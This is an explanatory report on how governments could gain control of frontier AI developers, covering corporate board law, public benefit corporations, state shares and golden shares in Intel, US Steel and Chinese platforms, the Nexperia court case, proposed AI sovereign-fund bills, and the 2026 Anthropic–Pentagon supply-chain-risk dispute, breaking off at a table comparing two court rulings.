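# Government Capture of Frontier AI Developers, and What Board Control Disputes Show

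## Who controls an AI company, and what it means for a state to capture one

Frontier AI developers train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Governments buy from these companies, regulate them, ask for early access to their models and sometimes take shares in related technology businesses. Most of this is ordinary government activity. The narrower worry about capture is that a government, or a few people inside one, could come to steer such a company for their own ends while its founding documents still commit it to a different purpose. How easily that could happen depends a good deal on company law, including who elects the directors, who can dismiss them, and what interests they may lawfully consider.

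### From shareholders to managers

OpenAI's commercial company and Anthropic are both incorporated in Delaware, the US state whose law governs a large share of American corporations. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, a board of directors manages the company or directs those who do, unless the charter provides otherwise. So founders can write a charter that gives some of the board's powers to someone else.

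Shareholders elect the directors, normally once a year. Under the defaults in the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* subchapter, each share carries one vote and the candidates with the most votes win (plurality voting), so an unopposed nominee could in principle be elected by a single vote. However, The Corporate Governance Advisor (2026) reports that nearly 66% of companies in the S&P 1500, an index of listed US companies, require some form of majority vote when a seat is uncontested.

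A charter can change almost all of this. It can give one class of shares the right to elect particular directors, give some shares many more votes than others, and give some directors more votes than others at board meetings. A person with a tiny economic stake can therefore elect most of the directors, and the ownership percentages of an AI company may reveal very little about who controls it.

Removal works in much the same way. Holders of a majority of the voting shares can dismiss any director, or the whole board, without giving a reason. But shareholders normally need a cause to remove directors who serve staggered terms, and if one class of shares elected a director, only holders of that class can vote the director out without cause. Nonprofit corporations, such as OpenAI's parent, have no shares and have more freedom to write their own rules.

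The board's own work is fairly limited in practice. *The Delaware Way*, the State of Delaware's plain-language guide to its company law, lists setting long-term plans and strategy and hiring and firing the executives; some major transactions also need the shareholders' consent. Managers do the rest, which in an AI company probably includes most of the choices an outsider would care about, such as what to train next, when to release it and which customers to turn away. Directors may also rely in good faith on what the company's officers tell them. A director who meets the company a few times a year learns about it mostly from managers' reports, so a board can have full legal authority over a decision and still hear about it late or not at all.

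### What directors owe, and to whom

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company owe duties of loyalty and care to the company and its shareholders. Loyalty means acting in good faith for the company's best interests and not for personal gain. It also rules out breaking the law for profit. Care means that directors inform themselves properly before deciding, and courts step in only for gross negligence. Under the business judgment rule, a court will not second-guess a decision, even one that turns out badly, if most of the board has no conflict of interest and acts carefully and in good faith.

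These directors may consider employees, customers or the public only so far as doing so helps the shareholders financially. If a government makes a lawful demand and refusing it would cost the company a third of its revenue, a director who votes to comply is doing the job as the law defines it. Directors' ordinary duties therefore do little to protect a company from financial pressure by a government.

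The public benefit corporation seems to address this, and both OpenAI's commercial company and Anthropic are organized as one. It is a for-profit company whose charter names a specific public benefit. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires its directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the named benefit. Delaware introduced the form in 2013. Nearly two dozen such companies now trade on public markets or plan to soon, according to *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations*, a commentary by the law firm Weil.

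The duty to balance is legally binding, but hardly anyone can enforce it. Directors owe no duty to the people the benefit is meant for. Only shareholders who together hold at least 2% of the shares can sue to enforce it. In a listed company, $2 million worth of shares is enough if that is less than 2%. In an unlisted company worth $500 billion, a 2% stake is worth $10 billion. The company must report on its progress toward the benefit every two years, but only to its shareholders, unless its charter or bylaws require publication.

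In July 2026, a court ruled on a change of control at MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation that lends to international students. MPower was running out of cash, and two of its lenders, which already held about a quarter of its common stock, offered a rescue. According to Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026), the lenders could convert debt into shares and raise their stake to about 85%, and a separate agreement let them name seven directors, a majority of the board. They also gained a say over mergers, new debt, charter changes and the hiring and firing of management. Other shareholders sued, arguing that a committee of independent directors had not looked hard enough for a better offer.

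In an ordinary company, the directors would have had to seek the best price reasonably available, a rule called Revlon after an earlier case. The Delaware Court of Chancery held that this rule does not apply to directors who must balance three interests, and it dismissed the suit. The statute protects directors of a public benefit corporation if they inform themselves, have no personal stake and reach a decision that some sensible person could support. The law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026) reads the ruling as confirming substantial protection for directors of companies with a mission.

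Public benefit corporation status makes directors safer when they turn down a rich bidder to protect the mission. It very likely also protects directors who hand a board majority to a new controller, if they record that they weighed the public benefit first. The status widens what directors may consider but doesn't determine who chooses them. It is also not hard to drop, because Delaware has not required a supermajority of shareholders to do so since 2020. A company that wants its purpose to survive a change of owner has to write stronger protection into its own charter.

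### National strategy offices

On the government's side, the actor to watch is often a national strategy office rather than a regulator. The term here means any body close to a head of government that sets national priorities for a technology and can direct ministries. Many countries now have one, but their powers over companies differ a lot.

South Korea's presidential National AI Strategy Committee is among the strongest bodies of its kind on paper. The committee, which the official English text of the law from KLRI (2026) calls the Presidential Council on National Artificial Intelligence Strategy, approves the country's AI master plan and decides on research strategy and investment. When it recommends changing a law or a system, the ministry concerned must draw up a plan to carry out the change. Its subcommittees also help to review and align the government's AI budget, which is 10.1 trillion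 won for 2026, about three times the year before. ITIF, a Washington think tank, likes the central planning, but its *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025) objects that this power over rules makes the committee "a de facto master regulator". That may overstate the committee's control over companies, which it influences through ministries and funding. DLA Piper's legal guide *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* finds no single primary supervisor under the Act and puts the science minister in overall charge. Most of the committee's work also takes place in its subcommittees, which have met about 300 times since September 2025, compared with two plenary sessions, according to Digital Today.

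Japan's office has more senior members but weaker powers. The prime minister chairs the Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters, and every other cabinet minister belongs to it. Under Article 25 of the *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (Japanese Law Translation, 2025), the headquarters may request documents and explanations from public bodies, and may ask anyone else for cooperation where it finds a particular need. Article 7 obliges businesses that develop or use AI to cooperate with government measures, but the Act sets no penalty for a company that declines. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* calls the approach cooperative, which seems right, though a request from a body that includes the whole cabinet may be harder to refuse than most.

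The American arrangement is the least settled. For eight months Susie Wiles, then chief of staff, alone coordinated the departments that deal with AI, according to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy*. That role rested on her closeness to the president. In late September 2026 the White House announced a "super intelligence" executive order together with an industry accord. Robles (2026) reported the vice president's stated preference for working with AI companies over regulating them in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. By October there was a task force of the same name, whose job was to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions", according to Curi (2026) in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*. The task force's leverage over a developer lies mostly in the departments it can coordinate, since they sign the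 contracts and apply the laws.

### Telling capture from ordinary government

Capture here means lasting control or influence, outside the limits of published law, that makes an organisation serve an outside party's interest instead of its stated purpose. A single favour is not capture, because it does not last. A safety rule that parliament passed is not capture either, even if the company strongly opposes it, because the rule is within published law. A government that owns shares and votes them openly for the company's stated purpose has not captured the company, because the company still serves that purpose.

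In practice nobody can observe whose interest a decision serves, and officials rarely announce a bad motive. Four questions help:

- Whose interest does the demand serve: the public's, or that of particular officials, a party or a rival company?
- Did the government publish the rule it is applying?
- Can the company appeal to someone independent of the official making the demand?
- Does the rule bind all comparable companies alike?

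Lawful regulation should do well on all of them. South Korea's AI Act is a public text, and its safety duties apply to any system above a set amount of training computation, whoever built it. That makes it regulation even if the threshold is a poor measure of risk, as ITIF thinks.

Ordinary procurement must be judged slightly differently, because a contract binds only the company that signs it. A government may want features that other customers do not, and it may buy elsewhere if the company refuses to provide them. This is ordinary procurement as long as the company risks losing only the sale. It is no longer ordinary procurement when officials use a contract to force changes in how the company treats its other customers, or punish a refusal with powers unrelated to purchasing.

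The same point applies to voluntary cooperation. In June 2026 a US executive order asked developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). The order gave officials no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). On those terms it is cooperation, and a developer has good reasons to agree. But the White House finalised the testing framework in August and did not release it, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported. That is a plain failure on publication, and it means outsiders cannot check whether officials ask every developer for the same things, or what happens to one that refuses. The secrecy doesn't amount to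 capture, since it can have honest security reasons and a company may still decline.

No single answer settles a case. For example, an order may bind one company because no other company has built the dangerous system. The most important question is whose interest is served. The other three are mainly evidence about it, because an official with a private aim has good reason to avoid a published rule, an appeal and equal treatment. A minister might telephone a chief executive and ask for a model that avoids criticising the minister's party. Nothing is published, there is no formal decision to challenge, no competitor gets the same request, and only the party gains. Complying for a week would be shabby, but the company would be captured if it kept complying because the minister could hurt it.

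### Ways in, and how many people each one takes

A government can gain control of a company in several ways. The most direct is to buy voting shares, or obtain a special share with vetoes or appointment rights far beyond its economic value (a golden share, when a state holds it), and put its own people on the board. It can also leave the board in place and use contracts, licences, investigations or threats to make the existing directors give way without breaching their duties. A less visible way is to win over the people who choose the board, such as trustees, members of a foundation or a few holders of powerful shares. Finally, it can win over the regulator, safety committee or outside evaluator whose approval everyone else relies on. Economists have mostly used "capture" for companies that win over their regulators, but a government can also capture a body that is supposed to be independent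 of it.

If a state could capture a company through votes, we can count the votes it would need. A minimal winning coalition is a group that can carry a decision but would fail if it lost any one member. A hypothetical company has seven directors. Five people own equal parts of a special class of shares, which elects four of the directors. Ordinary shareholders elect the other three.

On a seven-member board, passing a resolution takes four votes when every director attends. Under Delaware's default rules, however, four directors make a quorum and a majority of those present decides, so three directors can act for the company when three others are absent. The bylaws may lower the quorum to as little as one third of the board, which would let three directors hold a meeting and two of them pass a resolution.

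Changing the board's majority, rather than winning a single decision, requires four new directors, but no sitting director has to agree. It takes only three of the five special shareholders to vote out all four directors their class elected and choose replacements. None of the three has to sit on the board or own even 1% of the company's value. If two special shareholders already sympathise with the government, it needs to persuade only one more.

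A small change to the charter can alter how many shareholders it takes to fill every open board seat, even when ownership stays the same. Under cumulative voting, which Delaware permits, each holder gets as many votes per share as there are seats to fill and may give them all to one candidate. If five holders have one share each and four seats are open, three allied holders have twelve votes and the other two have eight. The two can put four votes behind each of two candidates. The three can then be sure of only two seats, because twelve votes spread over three candidates only ties. To be certain of all four seats, all five holders must agree, whereas three are enough under ordinary voting. With staggered terms, three are still enough under ordinary voting, but if the four seats come up over three years, those holders normally have to stay together through three annual elections.

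The count also has to reach the top of the chain of control. If one person can appoint and dismiss the five holders, the number is one. The count covers only the routes that depend on votes. A government that can credibly threaten most of the company's revenue may get all seven directors to comply at once without having won over any of them.

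## State shareholdings, special shares and government-appointed directors

In August 2025 the US government agreed to take a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, and promised to vote its shares as Intel's board recommends. This is among the mildest forms of state ownership. Other governments have obtained board seats for almost no money, or vetoes without any economic stake, and a Dutch court removed a chipmaker from its Chinese owner's control.

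### Intel: a passive stake

Under the terms in Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a disclosure to the US securities regulator, the government would pay out $8.87 billion and receive up to 433.3 million shares, at an average of $20.47 each. Intel was already due to receive this money under federal chip programmes, so the government mostly turned promised grants into shares. The holding is 9.9% of the company, counting shares that Intel may still have to issue, according to Bloomberg's *US Takes Nearly 10% Intel Stake, Clinching Unorthodox Deal* (2025). SiliconANGLE's *Trump says US government will take 10% stake in Intel* (2025) reported that the holding carries no board seat.

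The Department of Commerce, which holds the government's shares in Intel, must vote for the board's nominees and proposals and against any that the board does not recommend. It may vote as it likes if a proposal would breach the agreement, make the agreement hard to keep, or seriously harm Intel's relationship with the US government. The last exception is broad enough that the department could argue it was free to vote against a board nominee known for wanting to sue the government over export controls.

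The pledge mostly protects the current directors, because a tenth of the votes will normally go to them in any contest. Intel warned investors that other shareholders would have less influence over the choice of directors. The government's leverage over Intel probably comes more from its "substantial additional powers", in the words of the filing, over the laws and regulations that affect the company.

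The deal also gives the government leverage that doesn't depend on voting. If Intel stops owning at least 51% of its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, the government has a five-year right to buy up to 240.5 million more shares at $20 each. Buying all of them would increase its holding by more than half and dilute other shareholders' stakes.

The department could not sell its shares during the first year. After that it may sell only through broadly syndicated offerings, in which banks place shares with many investors, so it would struggle to sell the whole block to one favoured buyer. Intel may not be able to rely on the department's undertaking to vote with the board, because the department can amend the agreement on its own to comply with later changes in federal law. Intel also cautioned that enforcing a contract against the government is inherently uncertain.

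The US government's stake in Intel is no longer unusual. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that opposes such deals, counted direct federal stakes in 12 private firms by early 2026.

### China: one percent, a board seat and a Party committee

China has used much smaller holdings that come with a board seat. Officials call them special management shares, and Chinese rules on online news services have provided for them since 2017. In 2021 a company owned by three state bodies took 1% of Beijing ByteDance Technology, a subsidiary behind ByteDance's main Chinese apps. One of those bodies was a fund that the internet regulator helped set up. The stake came with one of the subsidiary's three board seats, which went to Wu Shugang, an official from the regulator.

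According to the social network Weibo's filings for US investors, a state-backed investor paid 10.7 million yuan, then about $1.5 million, for 1% of a Weibo operating subsidiary, one of its three board seats, and a veto over certain content decisions and some future fundraising. A state fund took a similar 1% stake in an Alibaba media subsidiary in 2023.

One percent of the votes would decide almost nothing at a shareholders' meeting, but the government-appointed director hears about plans before they take effect and has the regulator's licensing power behind any objection. These shares have no obvious expiry date, and a platform that wanted to buy one back would presumably need the same regulator's goodwill.

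ByteDance and Alibaba also train some of China's leading AI models. The special shares with known terms are in subsidiaries that publish news, video and social media, and it is unclear how much influence a state director has over the teams that build models. Other Chinese AI developers have taken ordinary state investment. Zhipu, for example, raised money in 2025 from investment companies owned by the cities of Hangzhou and Zhuhai. DeepSeek started without state investment, using money from its founder's hedge fund.

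A company can have a Communist Party committee even if the state owns no shares in it. The Party's constitution calls for a Party organisation wherever three or more members work, and China's Company Law requires companies to provide the conditions for its activities. In a state-owned enterprise, the committee discusses major decisions before the board does. In a private company, it has no formal vote on directors or sales, and its influence comes through people who hold posts in both the committee and the company. At ByteDance, Zhang Fuping was both the committee's secretary and a vice-president. A committee costs the state almost nothing and has no end date. It is the hardest of these instruments to judge because outsiders can rarely tell whether it is organising study sessions or deciding what the company will release.

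### US Steel: one share with vetoes

European governments made golden shares common in the 1980s and 1990s, when they sold off utilities and defence companies but wanted to keep some control over them. ECGI, a research network on corporate governance, describes a revival across Europe after a period when such shares seemed incompatible with the EU's single market. The United States acquired its first golden share in June 2025, as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy US Steel.

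The legal route ran through the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign acquisitions for threats to national security and can attach conditions to them. Friedman, McAllister and colleagues (2025), in *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement*, list what the share allows the government to do. It can appoint and remove one independent director. It can also block:

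- cuts to the investment that Nippon Steel promised
- a change of name or headquarters, or a move of the company's legal home abroad
- transfers of production or jobs out of the country
- significant purchases of competing US businesses
- certain decisions on plant closures, trade, labour and foreign sourcing

The US Steel share pays no dividend, carries no other votes and cannot be transferred. The charter also lets its holder block mergers, and any act taken without the required consent is void from the start, according to The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government ‘Golden Share’*.

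The government paid nothing for its special share in US Steel, which has no expiry date, and Nippon Steel agreed to invest about $11 billion. In September 2025 US Steel announced plans to close its steelworks in Granite City, Illinois, where 800 people worked. *Tools of Statecraft* (2026), a comment in the Harvard Law Review, recounts that the administration used its veto and the company complied.

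The golden share in US Steel is unusually tied to President Trump himself. Bauerle Danzman of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, quotes him as saying, "We have a golden share, which I control." The Deep Dive reports that the charter requires written consent from Trump or his chosen representative while he is president, and that the power then passes to the Commerce and Treasury departments. One person can therefore veto a merger at US Steel during Trump's presidency.

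*Tools of Statecraft* defends the arrangement on the grounds that the company consented to it, many of its terms resemble earlier CFIUS agreements, and a veto, unlike a fixed rule, leaves room for negotiation. The point about flexibility is fair, but consent counts for less when the company needs the government's approval to complete a $14.9 billion sale. The share does poorly on publication because the full security agreement is confidential, and on independent appeal because, as the same article explains, courts cannot review a president's finding that a deal threatens national security. Keeping a steelworks open is at least arguably a public aim, and US Steel's charter openly provides for the veto, so the Granite City decision alone is weak evidence of capture.

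A president could use CFIUS in a similar way at an AI developer only if a foreign investor were buying a stake. That could include a minority stake, since US law lets the committee review some of these in companies with sensitive technology.

### Nexperia: a court replaces the managers

The Dutch chipmaker Nexperia belonged entirely to Wingtech, a Chinese company that had paid more than 30 billion yuan for it between 2018 and 2020. In September 2025 the Dutch government invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no government had used before. Its order let the economy minister block or reverse company decisions. The government feared that the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who also controls Wingtech, was putting important technology and capabilities in Europe at risk.

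Some of Zhang's fellow directors separately went to the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which handles disputes about how Dutch companies are run. In October the court suspended Zhang. It appointed a temporary director with a decisive vote and moved all but one of Wingtech's shares to an administrator, according to the law firm Loyens & Loeff. Wingtech, which owned 100% of the shares, lost control within about a week without the Dutch state buying any shares or casting a vote.

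Whether the state was behind this is disputed. The Dutch government (2025) denied that it had decided on, or was responsible for, the suspension or the transfer of the shares. Its concerns still played a part, because the court's reasons included Nexperia's failure to keep commitments to the government. But the directors who sued had their own grounds, including Zhang's conflicts of interest. Dutch law requires directors to serve the company and its business, even against the wishes of a sole shareholder.

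The minister's order lasted less than two months. China blocked exports of Nexperia's chips, car factories in Europe stopped production lines for several weeks, and the minister suspended the order in November (DutchNews.nl, 2026). The court's measures have lasted far longer. The chamber later confirmed them and ordered a full investigation, according to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*.

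According to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026), the court went further in November 2026 and ordered Wingtech to withdraw claims from a Chinese lawsuit and stop obstructing the company, with fines of up to €300 million. It also confirmed that the officials it had appointed may look for investors willing to take a minority or majority stake. Wingtech calls the officials' plans expropriation. The officials deny this and say they are not now preparing to sell a majority stake. If they later sold one, a temporary measure would have led to a permanent change of ownership.

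The dispute has been costly for both sides. Nexperia had $2.04 billion in revenue in 2025 and booked $1.18 billion in one-off losses after it lost control of five Chinese subsidiaries (Evertiq, *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units*, 2026). It is seeking $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and three other defendants (Li, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*, 2026). Wingtech's shares lost more than 70% of their value in the first ten and a half months of 2026, and a Chinese court has frozen 2.1 billion yuan of assets belonging to Nexperia and a sister company (Yicai Global, *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*, 2026).

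This looks more like law enforcement than capture, since the government used a published statute and an independent court heard both sides. Such power also has limits, since the Dutch court could replace the managers in Nijmegen but not the ones in Dongguan. An AI developer with staff and data centres in two rival countries could split in the same way, though copying a model is much easier than moving a chip factory.

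### The same votes, counted

A hypothetical Delaware company has 1,000 ordinary shares with one vote each. Two candidates compete for each board seat, and shareholders other than the state cast 80% of their votes. By default, Delaware law requires a majority of all shares to approve a merger, so 501 shares must vote yes, and not voting has the same effect as voting no.

| What the state holds | Electing a director | Blocking a merger |
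|---|---|---|
| 10%, pledged to the board | Cannot elect its own candidate; a challenger to the board needs 411 of the other 720 votes (57%) | Cannot, if the board supports the merger and no exception applies |
| 10%, free to vote | Needs 311 of the other 720 votes (43%) | Needs 220 of the other 720 votes (31%) to be against |
| 50%, free to vote | Wins every seat, by 500 votes to at most 400 | Blocks it alone, because the others have only 500 shares |
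| One golden share on US Steel's pattern | Fills one seat by right and has no vote on the rest | Blocks it alone |

The golden share can block a merger as effectively as owning half the company, but it gives the state much less power to make the company act. US Steel had seven directors in July 2025, according to AIST's *U. S. Steel Announces its Board of Directors* (2025), so one government director joining them would have one vote in eight. A veto is enough for a state that wants a company to keep doing something, but a state that wants a new chief executive or a different product needs a board majority or threats.

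A state with 50% of the shares is very close to full control, because the other shareholders could tie an election only if all of them voted the same way.

### Stakes in AI developers: the 2026 proposals

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a U.S. Senate bill backed by Senator Bernie Sanders, would give the Treasury a 50% stake in each company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centres, AI chips, advanced robotics or large models. Each company would pay a tax in newly issued shares, which it would have to issue whatever its charter said. A further tax would apply to shares it issued later. Fortune (2026) reported Sanders's estimate that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay every American $1,000 a year.

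A seven-member commission inside the Treasury would vote the shares and elect as many directors to each board as the shares allowed. The president would choose the commissioners from lists drawn up by Senate and House leaders, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to the same party. The president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but the Supreme Court has been narrowing such protections and might strike this one down.

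If the commission decides by simple majority, four people could cast half the votes at every large AI company in the United States. The bill does include some safeguards. Commissioners could not own shares in the companies or work for them for five years after leaving the commission. The commission could not use its votes to coordinate the conduct of competitors, and it would have to publish them every quarter, which would make it considerably more open than the US Steel arrangement.

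The bill takes its 50% from each class of shares separately. At a company where a special class elects most of the directors, as at Anthropic, the fund would receive half of that class too. The votes in that class would then be evenly split, so the fund could block the election of new directors to those seats but could not elect its own without the other side's support. Under Delaware law, the sitting directors would stay until successors were elected.

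Another provision would give each AI business 90 days to separate from any parent that does other work. This would affect Google DeepMind most, because it would seem to force Alphabet, Google's parent company, to give DeepMind up.

The bill, S. 4825, is still only a proposal. Roll Call (2026) judged in June that it was unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress.

In June 2026 President Trump described a looser plan in which "pieces could be given to the American public", which would become a partner of the companies. He said that his views on economics and Sanders's "aren't that far apart". *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) relays reports that White House officials had been discussing donated equity with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for more than a year. By July Altman was suggesting that leading AI companies each give 5%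 to a US sovereign fund, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026).

These reports concern money more than control. Trump's remarks did not specify votes or board seats, and the voting power of a donated 5% would depend on which class of shares a company gave. With 5% of the ordinary votes, the government could not elect a director without allies, and non-voting shares would give it dividends but no vote. A small gift also gives the companies influence over the government, because a government that depends partly on their profits has a reason to regulate them gently. In *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, Wu (2026) opened a comparison of the options in November 2026 by remarking that Washington had decided to own a piece of AI. It had not yet settled on which piece, or on what terms.

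Whatever the merits of public ownership, the details that matter for control are who votes the shares, who can dismiss that person, and whether the votes become public.

### Whom a government's director serves

Delaware directors owe the same duty of loyalty regardless of who appointed them. Shareholders may generally vote for their own benefit, so a government can use its golden share to keep a loss-making plant open because it wants the jobs. But a director it appoints must vote based on whether keeping the plant open is good for the company.

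At US Steel, Department of Commerce officials hold both roles. Under Secretary William Kimmitt exercises the vetoes. David Shapiro, chief counsel of the department's Investment Accelerator, sits on the board, as Trump wrote in *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (2025). Each appointment lasts as long as the official works for the government, unless Trump decides otherwise. Friedman and colleagues describe the board seat as one for an independent director. Shapiro may well be independent of Nippon Steel, but could lose the seat if dismissed from government.

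Government-appointed directors face conflicts over information as well as votes. They hear about planned closures, acquisitions and disputes with regulators long before the public does, and a ministry would want that information. If US Steel's board were discussing whether to challenge a Commerce Department decision in court, its government director would be working for the opposing party. The usual remedy is for the director to declare the conflict and leave the room. The ministry can then make its case openly, as a shareholder or a regulator. Recusal does little to weaken a state that has a veto, but a state with only one board seat loses its say on the questions it cares about most.

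The veto attached to a golden share can stop the board from closing a plant, but the directors still owe their loyalty to the company as a whole. *Tools of Statecraft* therefore seems to go too far when it describes the golden share as obliging the company "to act loyally in the interest of the government-as-stockholder".

A government-appointed director has more freedom to act on the government's wishes at a public benefit corporation than at an ordinary company. If the charter states the public benefit broadly, many of a ministry's requests will fit within it. But the law protects directors who balance that benefit against shareholders' interests only if they have no personal stake in the decision, and a director whose salary depends on the ministry may not qualify.

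The Sanders bill would largely remove the conflict by changing the duty of the fund's directors. They would have to advance worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Doing so would be legally proper even if it went against the financial interests of the company and its other owners, and nobody could sue over it. The bill expressly overrides the duty to balance interests in a public benefit corporation.

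A director could then resist a minister's request by saying that it served none of the five goals, but the goals are broad enough to justify most requests, and the shareholders could no longer ask a court to check. The public would also learn less about what directors do than about how the commission votes. The bill calls for a yearly report on what commissioners do as members of company boards, but another clause bars anyone who sits on such a board from being a commissioner. Read literally, the report would cover nobody, and it would not have to include the directors the fund appoints.

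## State pressure without a board seat: Anthropic and the Pentagon

A government with no shares in a company and no say in choosing its directors can still severely penalize it for refusing a demand. In February 2026 the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, demanded that Anthropic drop two limits on military use of its Claude models. Anthropic refused, and within a week the department declared the company a risk to national security. A federal judge in California has since found this unlawful, but an appeals court in Washington has upheld a parallel decision under a different law.

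### How to press a company you do not own

The simplest way for the state to put pressure on a developer is through contract terms. A buyer as large as the Pentagon can put the same clause in every agreement, and a supplier that dislikes it can turn down the contract. Classified work also requires a facility clearance, which Anthropic obtained only after 18 months of vetting. Officials can close off that market by withdrawing the clearance. Judges have rarely reviewed the merits of such decisions since the Supreme Court's 1988 ruling in *Department of the Navy v. Egan*.

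Blacklisting goes further. A supply chain risk designation is a finding that a supplier endangers national security systems. It can bar the company from subcontracts as well as contracts, so other defence suppliers have to remove its products from their work for the department.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 works in the opposite direction, by letting the president force companies to accept government orders and fill them before other customers' orders. In 2020 the first Trump administration used it to make General Motors build ventilators. It is unclear whether the act could force an AI developer to drop its usage rules. The Commerce Department's regulations generally let a supplier reject an order if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale, or if the supplier does not sell the item. Anthropic could have argued that its restrictions were part of those terms, and the government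 could have replied that it wanted exactly the model it already had.

The Commerce Department usually writes export controls for a whole industry, but it can also tell a single company that a particular product now needs a licence. Nvidia disclosed in April 2025 that it had received such a notice about sales of its H20 chip to China, and expected charges of up to $5.5 billion. That August it agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from those sales in return for licences. Model developers buy such chips and sell to customers abroad, so export controls can affect them too.

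Finally, officials can just ask, as they did in the June 2026 executive order on testing models before release. A developer that needs contracts, clearances and licences from the same government may not feel free to decline.

### From a $200 million agreement to an ultimatum

Much of what is publicly known about the dispute comes from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the uncontested facts.

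US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the department was looser than its commercial policy and allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but it had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, and it could not change or switch off a model once the department had installed it.

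In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department wanted the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Under Secretary Emil Michael that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. Amodei also offered several times to help the department switch suppliers.

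The department was reasonably concerned about a supplier deciding which lawful military operations could use its software. Michael later testified that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call them in real time to request an exception. In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth instructed officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, so the demand was not aimed at Anthropic alone.

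Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's worries "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it did not, the department would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the rest of the government and from anyone affiliated with the department. Alternatively, Hegseth might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

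These threats are hard to reconcile, as Lin pointed out, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential. It would be strange to force a suspected saboteur to keep supplying software for military systems, although a defender of the department could fairly reply that many products are valuable even if their makers are untrustworthy.

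On 26 February Amodei announced that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree.

### 27 February to 4 March

On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as Hegseth's. Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful in the meantime. A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the designation and announced that no company doing business with the US military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

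Lin called this last part a secondary boycott because it threatened third parties for dealing with Anthropic. Taken literally, it would have stopped a firm that sells boots to the army from using Claude in its accounts department. The government later conceded that no statute allowed this, but Hegseth never withdrew it.

Agencies with no military role complied quickly. The federal housing finance regulator announced it was ending all use of Anthropic's products, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to authorise a Claude model.

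The formal designation followed on 3 March. It was based on a four-page memo that Michael had written the day before, one business day after Hegseth ordered the designation. Michael argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation, and that the risk had grown as the company behaved "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The department's regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, supplied it instead. The law also requires the secretary to tell Congress which milder measures the department considered, but Hegseth's letters described none.

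On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the letter designating it a risk, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." The email is probably more awkward for the government than any other evidence, because it suggests that Michael was still prepared to buy from a company the department had just labelled a potential saboteur.

The contract was worth at most $100 million a year on average, while Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", which is at least twenty times as much. Much of the pressure therefore came through Anthropic's other customers. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with worries about the government's actions.

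### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had used two laws. One is 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which Congress passed to protect the department's most sensitive computer systems. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which lets an excluded company petition the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

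Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 Act. Its judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against interfering with the military's AI supply during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The two courts issued their final rulings a month apart.

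| | Judge Lin, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September 2026 |
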